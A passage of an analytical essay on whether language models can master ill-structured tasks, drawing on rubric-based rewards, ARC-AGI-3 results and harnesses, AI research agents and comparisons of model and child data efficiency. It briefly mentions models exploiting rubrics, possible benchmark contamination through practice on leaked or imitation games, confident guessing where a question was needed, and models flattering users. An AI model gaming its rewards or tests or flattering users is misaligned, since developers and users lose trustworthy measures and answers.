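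In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, Ho also says that other work is hard to train on because, even if we can record what a skilled person did, it is hard to know how the alternatives would have turned out. Rubrics have the same problem, since if a model writes one from a single expert's answer, a different approach that would have worked just as well may lose marks. As an example of current limits, Ho says that even GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds at complex bioinformatics analyses only about 30% of the time.

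Ho started a company to sell training data for such work, so he gains if laboratories believe him. In selling it, he also assumes that models can learn judgement-heavy tasks once somebody builds suitable data. He therefore supports premise 2 much more than he supports the view that such tasks will stay out of reach.

According to The Decoder, Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the latest models are becoming more specialised. He says they are getting better at programming and advanced mathematics because those fields have clear rewards and plenty of data, while their language quality and simple logic stagnate or even decline. He thinks earlier models seemed general because they were trained on a broad range of text. Hunt is only about 40% confident in his view.

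Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, also describe AI systems surpassing human experts on "bounded, well-specified, evaluable" tasks between 2023 and 2026. This fits what Ho says, but a list of documented successes would probably include only such tasks, because researchers can show that a system has surpassed experts only on tasks they can evaluate. Showing that a model had become better than most people at running restaurants, for example, would be much harder.

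Experiments that vary the training are more informative. Zhang and colleagues tested several models on legal, moral and narrative reasoning, which the models had not been trained on. The starting model averaged 56.4 across the three tests. After training on mathematics with checkable answers, a model averaged 52.0, mainly because its reasoning became so long that many answers to the narrative test were cut off. With a penalty for length, the average was 56.1, so the mathematics training made almost no difference.

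Training on checkable formatting instructions, such as a required word count, gave an average of 56.7. It also caused the kind of specialisation that Hunt describes. The model's score for following such instructions rose from 84.0 to 89.4, but its scores fell from 71.0 to 63.8 on Arena-Hard's hard prompts and from 51.6 to 42.5 on creative writing.

QUBRIC did much better, with an average of 62.7, though it had also trained only on general instructions. The largest gain was in Chinese legal reasoning, where the score rose from 54.0 to 62.8. There, the model improved most on open-ended writing and advice, and least on questions that depended on legal knowledge. A judge model marked the legal and moral tests. But the narrative test has exact answers, and the score on it rose from 64.5 to 68.8. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

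Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, found a similar pattern with a shopping assistant. When they used only checkable rewards, 38.7% of its replies met human experts' standard for helpfulness. With a rubric for each question, 65.0% did.

These results support sceptics' doubts that skills learned from mathematics transfer to tasks with no checkable answer. But they count against the stronger claim that models can't improve at those tasks, because legal advice and creative writing improved once the rewards assessed more than a final answer.

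*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tests the effects of prompts and rewards separately. It trained small Qwen and Llama models on either mathematics or general conversation, with either an automatic check or a preference model as the reward. Open-ended skills improved substantially only with a preference model, and they improved more when the prompts were more open-ended. With an automatic check, progress levelled off regardless of the prompts. But models trained on conversation with a preference model improved at mathematics and programming almost as much as models trained on mathematics with checked answers.

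In that study, skill spread between domains mainly in the direction that developers needed least. The study also suggests that small models can improve at mathematics without a reward that checks mathematics, perhaps because training draws out abilities they acquired in pretraining. The models had a fixed limit on answer length and did not use extended reasoning, so the finding may not apply to the long chains of reasoning behind recent successes in mathematics.

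Unequal investment may also explain some of Ho's pattern, including the gap between programming and legal advice. Ho told Roytburg that billions of dollars had gone into work with checkable results. But laboratories presumably invested in programming partly because its rewards were easier to build. Most of the experiments on transfer used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and they did not test long strategic work, such as running a campaign.

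### Where the specification goes

Rubric criteria differ in how much they leave to the judge, as an example from Zhang and colleagues shows. One criterion requires an answer to explain that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, which a judge with no knowledge of physics could check. Another requires a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands, so the judge has to know the physics and supply most of the specification.

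Experts can supply their judgment before training begins. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at the investment company Vanguard to turn questions into better search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. Their reasons fell into four categories, such as whether a query kept the important names and numbers, which became the rubric's criteria. The researchers tested the rubric against held-out expert grades, then used a frozen judge model to apply it throughout training on 79,000 questions.

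With a simple pass-or-fail reward, only 6.5% of groups of attempts had any differences in reward to learn from. Combining the rubric with an automatic search score raised this to 44%, and search results improved by up to 6%. This was an easier test than financial advice would be, because the questions came from a public set with known answers, and part of the reward came from checking for those answers.

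In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) wrote general instructions for a judge model to follow when making rubrics. They started from an expert's draft, let a model propose changes, and kept those that brought the judge's decisions closer to human choices on about 2,000 pairs of answers. The judge uses the instructions to write new criteria for each pair of answers it compares. It isn't retrained, and people can read and edit the instructions.

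These methods move the specification into rubrics, judges and the experts behind them, but people now have to specify much less. DeepSeek needed 66,000 judged pairs for its preference model, whereas Bansal and colleagues needed about 100 graded examples and Jia and colleagues about 2,000 pairs, though for different tasks. This is possible largely because a judge model has already learned from its training text what people tend to regard as a clear explanation or a good story, so nobody had to write those standards down as an objective.

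The sceptic should therefore weaken premise 2's claim about objectives. Language models can improve at tasks that have only rough standards, as long as a judge can apply those standards well enough and developers stop training or change the rubric before the model learns to exploit it. But developers can be vague about the objective partly because the judge was trained on so much text, which makes these methods more dependent on vast data.

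These methods also depend on someone recognising good work. An expert can write a rubric that rewards better answers than the expert could produce, because good work is often easier to recognise than to produce. But the rubric cannot reliably reward a quality that neither the expert nor the judge can recognise.

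## Tasks whose goal the system must work out for itself

Unit tests, rubrics and preference models guide a model during training, but users may later give it tasks with vague or unstated goals. Only testing can show whether a model trained on clear objectives does badly on such tasks, as a sceptic may expect.

### Simon's architect

Roitblat holds that AI succeeds on well-structured problems only after people have done the hard part, which is giving them structure. Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, thought that no real boundary separates well-structured problems from the rest. Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, listed six conditions that a well-structured problem should meet:

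1. There is a definite test for a solution, which a machine can apply.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
3. It can represent every move it might consider.
4. It can represent everything it might learn about the problem.
5. If it has to act in the world, it can predict the effects of its actions exactly.
6. All of this takes a practicable amount of computation.

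Few problems meet all six conditions. Even proving a theorem may not, although a program can check the proof, because a mathematician may find her proof through an analogy with another theorem, and nobody can list in advance every analogy she might use. Simon thought that ingenuity generally means going beyond the original formulation in this way. For example, the solution to the cut chessboard puzzle uses the colours of the squares, which aren't in the rules about placing dominoes. Likewise, GPT-6 Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture by counting arrangements of points that aren't in the conjecture's statement. By Simon's conditions, neither problem is fully well structured.

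Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem is designing a house. An architect has no definite test for a good house, and nobody could list all the materials she might consider. She starts with a budget and a few of the client's wishes. She splits the house into a floor plan and a structure, then keeps dividing the structure until she reaches parts with measurable goals, such as heating that keeps the rooms at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside. Simon describes design problems like this one as well structured "in the small" and ill structured "in the large".

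The same method works for the restaurant, up to a point. The owner cannot calculate whether she is saving the business, but she can work out whether lunches cover their costs and compare her rent with the neighbours'. Simon warns that solutions to the parts may interfere with each other. An architect may break a requirement she met earlier without noticing, and an owner who shortens the menu to cut costs may lose the customers who came for the dishes she dropped.

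Like Roitblat, Simon held that problems in the world become well structured only when somebody prepares them for a solver, and that much of the effort goes into this preparation. But he thought one system could both prepare problems and solve them. His design paired a program that solves well-structured problems with a large memory, which supplies new requirements and options whenever the system recognises something relevant in the problem. He saw no need for a new kind of mechanism, though most programs of his day lacked such a memory.

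In 1973 this was a hopeful guess. Language models now have such a memory, because pretraining leaves them with much of what architects and restaurant owners have written about their work. If Simon was right, they should be able to structure problems like the ones in their training text. His account gives less reason to expect success on problems where nothing in memory is useful.

### Games with no instructions

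The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, designed ARC-AGI-3 so that memory would help as little as possible. The benchmark has 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, collide and sometimes pursue goals. The instructions tell a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what counts as winning.

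In the game tu93, for example, the player moves through a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model handled this game in a set-up that let it write and run its own programs. The model first wrote a program for finding its way through the maze, then one for the rules of combat and another for the movements of the patrols. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Simon described a robot that would work in much the same way, revising its picture of a problem whenever its observations did not match its expectations.

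The score for each level depends on how many actions the model takes:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

The number of human actions is roughly the median among people who completed the level the first time they saw it. If that number is 10 and the model takes 20, the model scores 25% on the level. A level can earn up to 115%, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Testers stop a model when it has used five times the human number of actions, so a level finished just before that limit earns about 4%. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action.

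Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. Suppose a model matches people on the first and third levels, takes twice as many actions on the second, and never finishes the fourth. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1)/15, or 30%. The final score is the average over all the games.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people do, would have scored 6.7%. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions and 99.9% under other conditions.

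The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean a typical person can solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark if at least two of them finished every level.

Some of the early failures may have come more from trouble reading the board than from trouble finding the goal. *DiG-bench* (2026) replaced the coloured grids in five of the public games with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, although its preview version had scored only 0.40% on the official test. The rewritten games lost some of their spatial logic, and the public games are easier than the ones behind the official score. Still, the result suggests that the model could often find a hidden rule once it could read the board.

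*ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception was not the obstacle. In one game, shown in the same format both times, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on its own and 97.1% with software that outside researchers had written to help it. But that software let the model run code to extract information from earlier frames, so it may have helped the model perceive the game as well as plan.

### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

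A harness is the software that shows a model each position and sends its move back to the game. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model can keep only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long. As *VISTA* (2026) notes, later levels of a game reuse its mechanics and add new ones, so a player that loses track of earlier discoveries will do worse.

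OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, cd82, but that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed records.

The effect of these settings on that model's overall score is harder to determine. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared 38.3% under the new settings with 7.8% in the official harness, almost a fivefold rise, but OpenAI reported in its title that the scores tripled. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's score on the easier public games as 13.33%, about a third of 38.3%. The Decoder's two figures may therefore come from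 different sets of games.

For Astra the comparison is cleaner, because ARC Prize ran both harnesses on the same private games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says independent critics attribute Astra's records to "heavy prompt optimization". That seems a poor description of the 99.9%. Neither retained reasoning nor a condensed record gives the model any information about the games, and the people who took the test could also remember their reasoning between moves. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts general settings available to all of a provider's customers, but rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

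The 99.9% is therefore a reasonable measure of what Astra can do in these games, while the 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the other harness.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even in games the models could solve. It now says that once a leading model has worked out a game's mechanics, it generally plays within the human range. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

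### Practice on similar games

A high score means less if the model has practised on very similar games. Developers could have a model invent puzzles in the style of a benchmark, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that succeeded. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this can produce millions of examples, enough that the model has little left to work out during the test. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. While solving one of their puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", using ARC's numbers for the colours even though the prompt had not mentioned that numbering.

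For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published only 25 of the 135 games and made the private ones harder and deliberately different. It also checked that no two games were so alike that one short program could solve both. The official scores come from 55 private games. Companies' models play these through the companies' own servers, which creates a small risk of a leak. Lukas Donkers, who helped develop the games, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that laboratories could train on the private games if they leaked.

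ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't address how much the model had practised on similar games. Astra still scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". Perhaps it reasoned in its visible notes instead, or perhaps a good record of past moves explains most of the score. But a sceptic may reasonably suspect that a model that needs so little reasoning has seen this sort of game before.

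If Astra did practise on a million imitation games, each with a clear winning condition, as suspected, that would support premise 2 but not the sceptic's conclusion. The private games have different rules and goals from any that OpenAI could have copied, so practice would have had to teach Astra a general way of working out the goal of an unfamiliar game. People who defend language models claim that practice does this. The sceptic would have to show that the skill stops working outside small coloured grids, which is possible.

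Zeng and colleagues provide some evidence that earlier models already had much of the ability. Their harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, test it against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Without any change to their weights, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 98.98% on the public games. The researchers reran low-scoring games with Fable 5 and kept the better result, and ARC Prize has not verified the figure. People supplied the procedure, so Roitblat could count it as a human contribution. Astra, by contrast, developed its own compact notation for tracking objects and rules when it had only its notes to rely on.

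Another reason ARC Prize distrusts results from specially built harnesses is that one harness took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another. ARC Prize also considers scores on the public games worthless as a measure of progress, since a program that replays human moves gets 100% on them.

When Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, released the benchmark, it wrote that models could automate a field only if they had enough knowledge of it and the field offered exact feedback on correctness. This is close to the sceptic's premise 2. Six months later, a model was winning games that gave it no instructions. But the designers had still set an exact winning condition for every game in advance, and players knew they had met it when the level ended. ARC Prize says that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals", and does not claim that Astra is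 AGI.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, makes a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He calls the result impressive and is pleased that the model builds symbolic models of the games, as he has long said AI should. But he thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he suspects the model will have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. The restaurant owner, for example, gets no signal like a game's next level to show that she has solved her problem. She can see from the accounts that she is losing less money, but she must decide whether that is enough or whether she would rather close and do something else.

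### Requests that leave something out

Most people who use a language model have a goal, but they often describe it badly. Someone who asks for "a summary of our sales" may want two paragraphs for investors or forty pages for an auditor. A player can learn about a game by trying different keys, but a model that writes the wrong summary may get no feedback until the user complains, so it is usually quicker to ask the user first.

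Training against automatic checks may discourage models from asking questions. If a model responds to an ambiguous problem with a question, a checker that expects a final answer gives it 0, whereas a guess sometimes scores 1. GRPO would then make guessing more likely, unless developers built tasks in which something could answer the model's questions. Some of the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified accidentally left out details and gave the model nobody to ask, and GPT-5.2 filled one such gap from memory. It could not have memorised a private company's software, so the same habit would produce a confident guess there.

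The companies say their models have improved at this. At Astra's launch, OpenAI claimed "substantial improvements in understanding user intent". According to Live Science, Niko Grupen of Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra "surfaces unsupported assumptions" and converts gaps into "concrete drafting positions". A customer's praise in a launch announcement is weak evidence. It is also unclear whether we should want a model to convert gaps into drafting positions. A lawyer may welcome a sensible proposal that she can reject, but if the gap concerns what her client wants, she needs to know that nobody has asked the client.

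A better test would use pairs of requests that differ in one detail. For example, one version would include the delivery date and the other would leave it out. A good model would go ahead with the first and ask about the date in the second. A model that always asked or never asked would fail one request in each of these pairs. The test should also leave out some details that don't matter and check that the model doesn't ask about them, since needless questions are nearly as much trouble as failing to ask.

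Even a test in which the experimenter removes a known fact would be easier than the architect's job, because somebody has the answer and only has to be asked. Simon says in the 1973 paper that the architect's client doesn't have all the answers. A full conversation between them will still leave the goals of the design quite incomplete, and clients expect a distinguished architect to supply many of the constraints herself. To test a model on this, researchers would have to judge whether it had proposed a goal that the client was glad to adopt. They could ask the client, but different clients would answer differently, and a client might change his mind after living in the house.

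### Research with and without a target

AI systems that do research offer a more demanding comparison, because researchers can either give the system a target or let it find its own. Alignment failures, in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, can make good targets. If a model flatters its users, for example, researchers can measure how often it does so before and after a change. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported successful mitigations for ten alignment failures, each of which someone had already decided needed fixing.

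A system that is given an objective may still need people to supply the method. ASI-Bench, a set of 60 research tasks from 11 scientific fields, tests this by varying the guidance that systems get, from the full method to only the objective and the data. According to a November 2026 press release from Unizen AI, a Swedish company, the average score across 18 combinations of models and agents fell by 24.29 points, to 26.62 out of 100, when the systems had to find the method themselves. The best score fell less, from 72.29 to 51.60.

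Unizen AI gains from making the drop look important, because it was promoting its own engine, which doesn't read the guidance and so loses nothing without it. But if the figures are right, clear objectives were not enough for most systems. About half of the average score depended on people telling the systems how to proceed. Simon would say that people had done some of the structuring and that the best systems could do more of it themselves.

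In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on a less defined task. They gave the agents questions from two unpublished pieces of research and compared the results with the judgment of the original researchers. The agents managed the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Two cases is a small sample, and reviewers at the leading AI conferences reject most submissions. The original authors also had their own idea of a good answer and may have judged a different one harshly. The studies gave their systems different work, so we can't attribute the whole contrast with the ten alignment failures to the lack of a target. Still, a sceptic would predict this pattern. The agents could carry out experiments but struggled to produce answers that experts considered worthwhile, and no program could score them on that.

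OpenAI's account of its progress is consistent with this. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and added that people still set research priorities. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a company has good reasons to keep control of its priorities even if a model could choose them well.

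Hassabis considers choosing the question the hardest part of science, so he would expect AI to master it last. One reason to agree is that feedback on a question comes so late. Mathematicians needed decades to learn how fruitful some of Erdős's problems would be, and a laboratory can't replay those decades with a different list of problems.

A possible reply is that people have left a long record of which research questions turned out well, and a model could learn from it in pretraining, much as it learns what makes a good story. The model might then choose questions about as well as an experienced referee, which would be useful and more than many researchers can do. But learning from the record might also make the model favour questions that resemble past successes, and the record may offer little guidance on a new kind of question.

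### Inventing new causes

Tom Zahavy goes further in *LLMs can't jump*, arguing that language models fail at inventing new causes. Two episodes from astronomy illustrate what this could mean. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws predicted, and Urbain Le Verrier worked out that the pull of an unseen planet could explain the difference. Astronomers soon found Neptune close to where he said it would be. Mercury's orbit was slightly wrong too, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. Einstein explained the orbit in 1915 with general relativity, in which mass curves space and time.

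Neptune was a new cause of a familiar kind, since astronomers already knew that planets pull on each other. Le Verrier could search among possible planets for one with the right mass and orbit. That search could not have led him to Einstein's theory, because curved space and time was a new kind of cause. If Zahavy means that models can't posit an unseen cause of a familiar kind, the ARC-AGI-3 results are evidence against his claim, because Astra had to infer hidden rules from what it saw, predict what would happen next and correct itself when it was wrong. If he means that models can't posit new kinds of cause, the games provide no evidence either way, because the designers built them only from basic ideas about objects, space, physics and agents.

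The mathematical proofs don't settle it either. They may well contain new ideas, but a theorem has no cause to discover.

Hassabis's 1910 test, with general relativity as the target, would examine the stronger claim directly, but a failure would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1910 than developers now use to train a leading model, so the model might fail because it had too little data to become a competent physicist. Almost all competent physicists in 1910 also failed to find the theory. A success would be much more informative, provided that the training data contained nothing written after 1910.

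Even if Zahavy is right about new kinds of cause, that would lend little support to premise 3. The sceptic's argument starts from abilities that ordinary people have, and ordinary people do not invent new kinds of cause. The woman with the restaurant has to discover whether her trouble is the menu, the rent or something she hasn't thought of yet, such as roadworks that keep lunch customers away. These are all familiar kinds of cause, but they are hard to tell apart because she has only one restaurant and a few months of accounts.

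## How much data language models need compared with people

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes about 210 million words by the age of 18. He rounds this to 200 million tokens, though the true count would be somewhat higher because tokens are shorter than words. By his count, the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the 18-year-old's total, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold, which would require 200 trillion tokens.

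The figures developers have published are near the bottom of his range. DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and in 2025 Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models. These give ratios of 74,000 and 180,000. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their totals, so outsiders can't check the top of the range.

Researchers have measured more directly how much speech children hear. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) describes recording 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, in most cases for over 900 days. Software transcribed the speech near each child, and found between 6 and 27 million words for each of the eight children in a follow-up paper. At Patel's rate, a child awake for 12 hours a day would hear about 26 million words by the age of three. His estimate is therefore at the high end for young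 children, although the microphones missed anything the children heard away from home.

So the ratio is about right, but it doesn't measure sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The adult and the model don't reach the same level, since the model can prove theorems the adult couldn't follow but can't run a kitchen as the adult can. To compare their sample efficiency, we have to hold either the data or the skill fixed.

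### Models on a child's ration of words

Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM Challenge have competed to train the best language model with training text limited to either 10 million or 100 million words. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that the rules allow up to ten passes through the text and set no limit on computing power.

The main test consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A typical pair might be "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Individual people score about 90%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the results and reports that the best model scored 81%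 after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million.

Ten million words is roughly a millionth of a leading model's training data, and it was enough for most of this test. Grammar is therefore not the main reason developers need trillions of tokens. *Baby Scale* (2026) found something similar with transcripts from individual children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, its models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on word meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text.

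The BabyLM scores make the models look more data-efficient than they are in some ways. Ten passes through 100 million words give a model a billion words of practice, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The best model, GPT-BERT, also learned partly by filling in blanks using the words on both sides. GPT-2, an older model that only predicts the next token, scored 75% after training on 100 million words.

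Models also did much worse on some constructions that children master. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a child moves the second "is", not the first, to the front. GPT-2 hardly beat chance on tests of forming questions, and it did no better when trained on 50 million words than on 10 million. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that by age five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process sentences much as adults do.

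A GPT-2 model trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same grammar score as one trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. If children do better than models partly because parents speak to them simply, simple speech helps them in a way that these models cannot use. Most of this evidence concerns English, though Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that this year's challenge would add a track that also covers Dutch and Chinese.

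### Children speed up

In August 2026 several outlets reported that babies still learn language better than AI does. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) relayed expert interviews from MIT Technology Review rather than a single study. Michael Frank, a Stanford cognitive scientist who was among the experts, said toddlers can produce sentences after 10 to 30 million words. He said that if you train GPT-2 on 30 million, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid".

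The same month, Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, offered a possible explanation. He used records of 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, whose parents had marked the words their child could say on a standard list at least three times. He then fitted a model of how a child's odds of saying a given word rise with age. In simplified form, it is:

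odds = c × age^κ

Here c depends on the child and the difficulty of the word. If every hour of listening counted equally, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. Frank's estimates of κ for five groups of children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

If a child has a one in eight chance of saying "spoon" at 15 months, the odds are 1 to 7. With a κ of 10.6, those odds grow by a factor of (18/15)^10.6, or about 7, by 18 months, so the child is then about as likely to say the word as not. With a κ of 1, the chance would rise only to about 15%. Frank points out that a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

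He also trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and measured how quickly the models got better at predicting each word. The models' κ values clustered around 1. Each doubling of the data removed about the same share of the remaining error, while children learned more from each new hour than from the one before.

This could explain much of the gap, because an advantage that grows with experience soon becomes very large. But Frank's formula uses age as a stand-in for experience, so κ also reflects improvements in children's memory and control of their mouths. GPT-2 is also a small model from 2019. Frank acknowledges that models can learn to pick things up from context, but says this typically takes vastly more data than a child receives.

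A Princeton project had more success with a child's data. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, trained a network separately on the speech around each of the eight children, one day at a time and in the original order. The network discovered sounds that correspond to English phonemes and learned thousands of words, at close to the child's own pace. After each day's speech, it replayed a sample from earlier days, which was key to its success.

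The network counted as having learned a word once it could reliably predict the word's sequence of sounds, even if it had not learned the meaning. It was also trained on clean synthetic speech generated from the transcripts, without household noise. The researchers used three settings, including the amount of replay, to account for differences between children, which makes the close match in pace less surprising. So neural networks can learn much of a language's sounds and sentence structure from roughly as much data as a child gets, but nobody has yet shown that they can learn meaning as well from that amount.

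### What children see and touch

Children also take in far more than words. In April 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI chief* (2024). By this count, people are not data-efficient learners. LeCun still considers models trained on text a dead end, because he thinks most human knowledge isn't language.

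Patel thinks that sensory experience would bring a person's total to only tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Even 500 billion would be about a thirtieth of what DeepSeek used. LeCun's estimate is at least a thousand times larger than Patel's, presumably because LeCun counts the raw signal from the eyes, most of which barely changes from one second to the next.

Whichever count we use, people who are born blind miss nearly all the visual data and are as intelligent as everyone else. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in much less language than his 200 million tokens. This is strong evidence that people's intelligence doesn't come from the sheer quantity of sensory data they take in. It doesn't show that people could become intelligent without any senses, since a blind child still hears, and learns the shape of a cup by holding it. Helen Keller is a harder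 case for LeCun's view, because she lost her sight and hearing at 19 months but learned language from words spelled into her hand and later earned a university degree.

What children do with their senses may matter more than how much data their senses deliver. The psychologist Caroline Rowland says in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* that children seek out experiences and adapt their learning in response, for instance by crawling towards a new toy or pointing at it. Keller could also reach for things and ask what they were. A language model in pretraining cannot choose which text it receives next.

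In a 2024 study covered by Scientific American, a model trained on video from one child's head-mounted camera learned to recognise simple objects such as a ball. Its lead author, Wai Keen Vong, argued that the right type of data could narrow the gap dramatically. More recently, researchers at Meta, Stanford and elsewhere tested models on about 1,000 hours of such video from many children. According to a Turkish news report, DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, even the most advanced models fell short of expectations. A larger collection might give better results, since a thousand hours is less than three months of a toddler's waking life, but a model learning from recordings still can't choose where to go, as a crawling child can.

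### What evolution supplies

Another reply is that people get their pretraining from evolution, but the human genome holds much less data than a language model's weights. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so holds two bits, for a total of about 775 megabytes. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a polemical page on Wellesley College's computer science site, compares a similar figure with the roughly 12 gigabytes of memory that a small Llama model with 8 billion weights needs. Patel puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, presumably by counting a whole byte for each base pair, and says that the leading models take up terabytes. The genome also has to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain, and it can't contain French, because a baby from any country will learn French if she grows up among French speakers.

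So people cannot have inherited anything like a trained model's weights, but they may still have inherited a good deal of knowledge. The Swaddle's *Kids' Brains Absorb 1.5 MB of Data* reports an estimate by the psychologist Steven Piantadosi that a person learns about 1.5 megabytes of information in mastering a native language. That is about a five-hundredth of the genome's capacity. If a whole language takes up so little space, the genome could hold many useful assumptions about objects, faces and grammar.

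Patel thinks evolution mainly contributed good rules and objectives for learning. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone told him the objectives were more important. An objective can be compact. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, newborns minutes old prefer to look at blobs arranged like a smiling face. This preference needs far less storage than a description of every face a baby will meet, and it directs the baby's attention to the people she will learn from.

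In a Japanese experiment, simulated robots learned better when they were given an extra objective. Herald Business' *Curiosity made robots learn like children* describes a virtual crane that learned to carry out spoken-style commands. Some of the robots earned points only for completing the task. Others also earned points when their predictions about what they would see were wrong, and when they moved in new ways. After 60,000 rounds of training, the first group succeeded 41% of the time and the curious group 85.1%. The curious robots ignored their tasks and wandered about for a while before improving sharply. The experiment shows that innate curiosity could save a learner a lot of practice, but it tested only one simulated machine with a few commands and doesn't show that curiosity explains how quickly children learn.

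If Marblestone is right, premise 2 describes people better than sceptics suppose, because people also learn from objectives that were set for them in advance. These objectives are not well specified in the sense used earlier. A taste for sugar, for example, ranks meals quite differently from how a doctor would. But pain, curiosity and the wish for approval can guide learning almost anywhere, including in a failing restaurant, whereas a unit test works for only one program.

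Developers could try to build similar drives into models, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* raises the possibility of giving AI systems innate concepts such as space, time and quantity. Premise 4 doesn't cover either of these changes in method.

### How many subjects a model learns

A leading model also learns far more than any person. It can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and the history of Peru. LeCun estimated in 2024 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train such a model. It would be unfair to count all this text but test the model only on what an ordinary adult knows.

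A rough calculation suggests that breadth accounts for a large part of the ratio, but probably not all of it. If we divide 10 trillion tokens equally among 1,000 subjects, each gets 10 billion, which is still 50 times what a person hears and reads on all subjects while growing up. The model would have to cover 50,000 subjects before each one's share fell to the person's total. Real subjects overlap and vary in size, so this is only an illustration.

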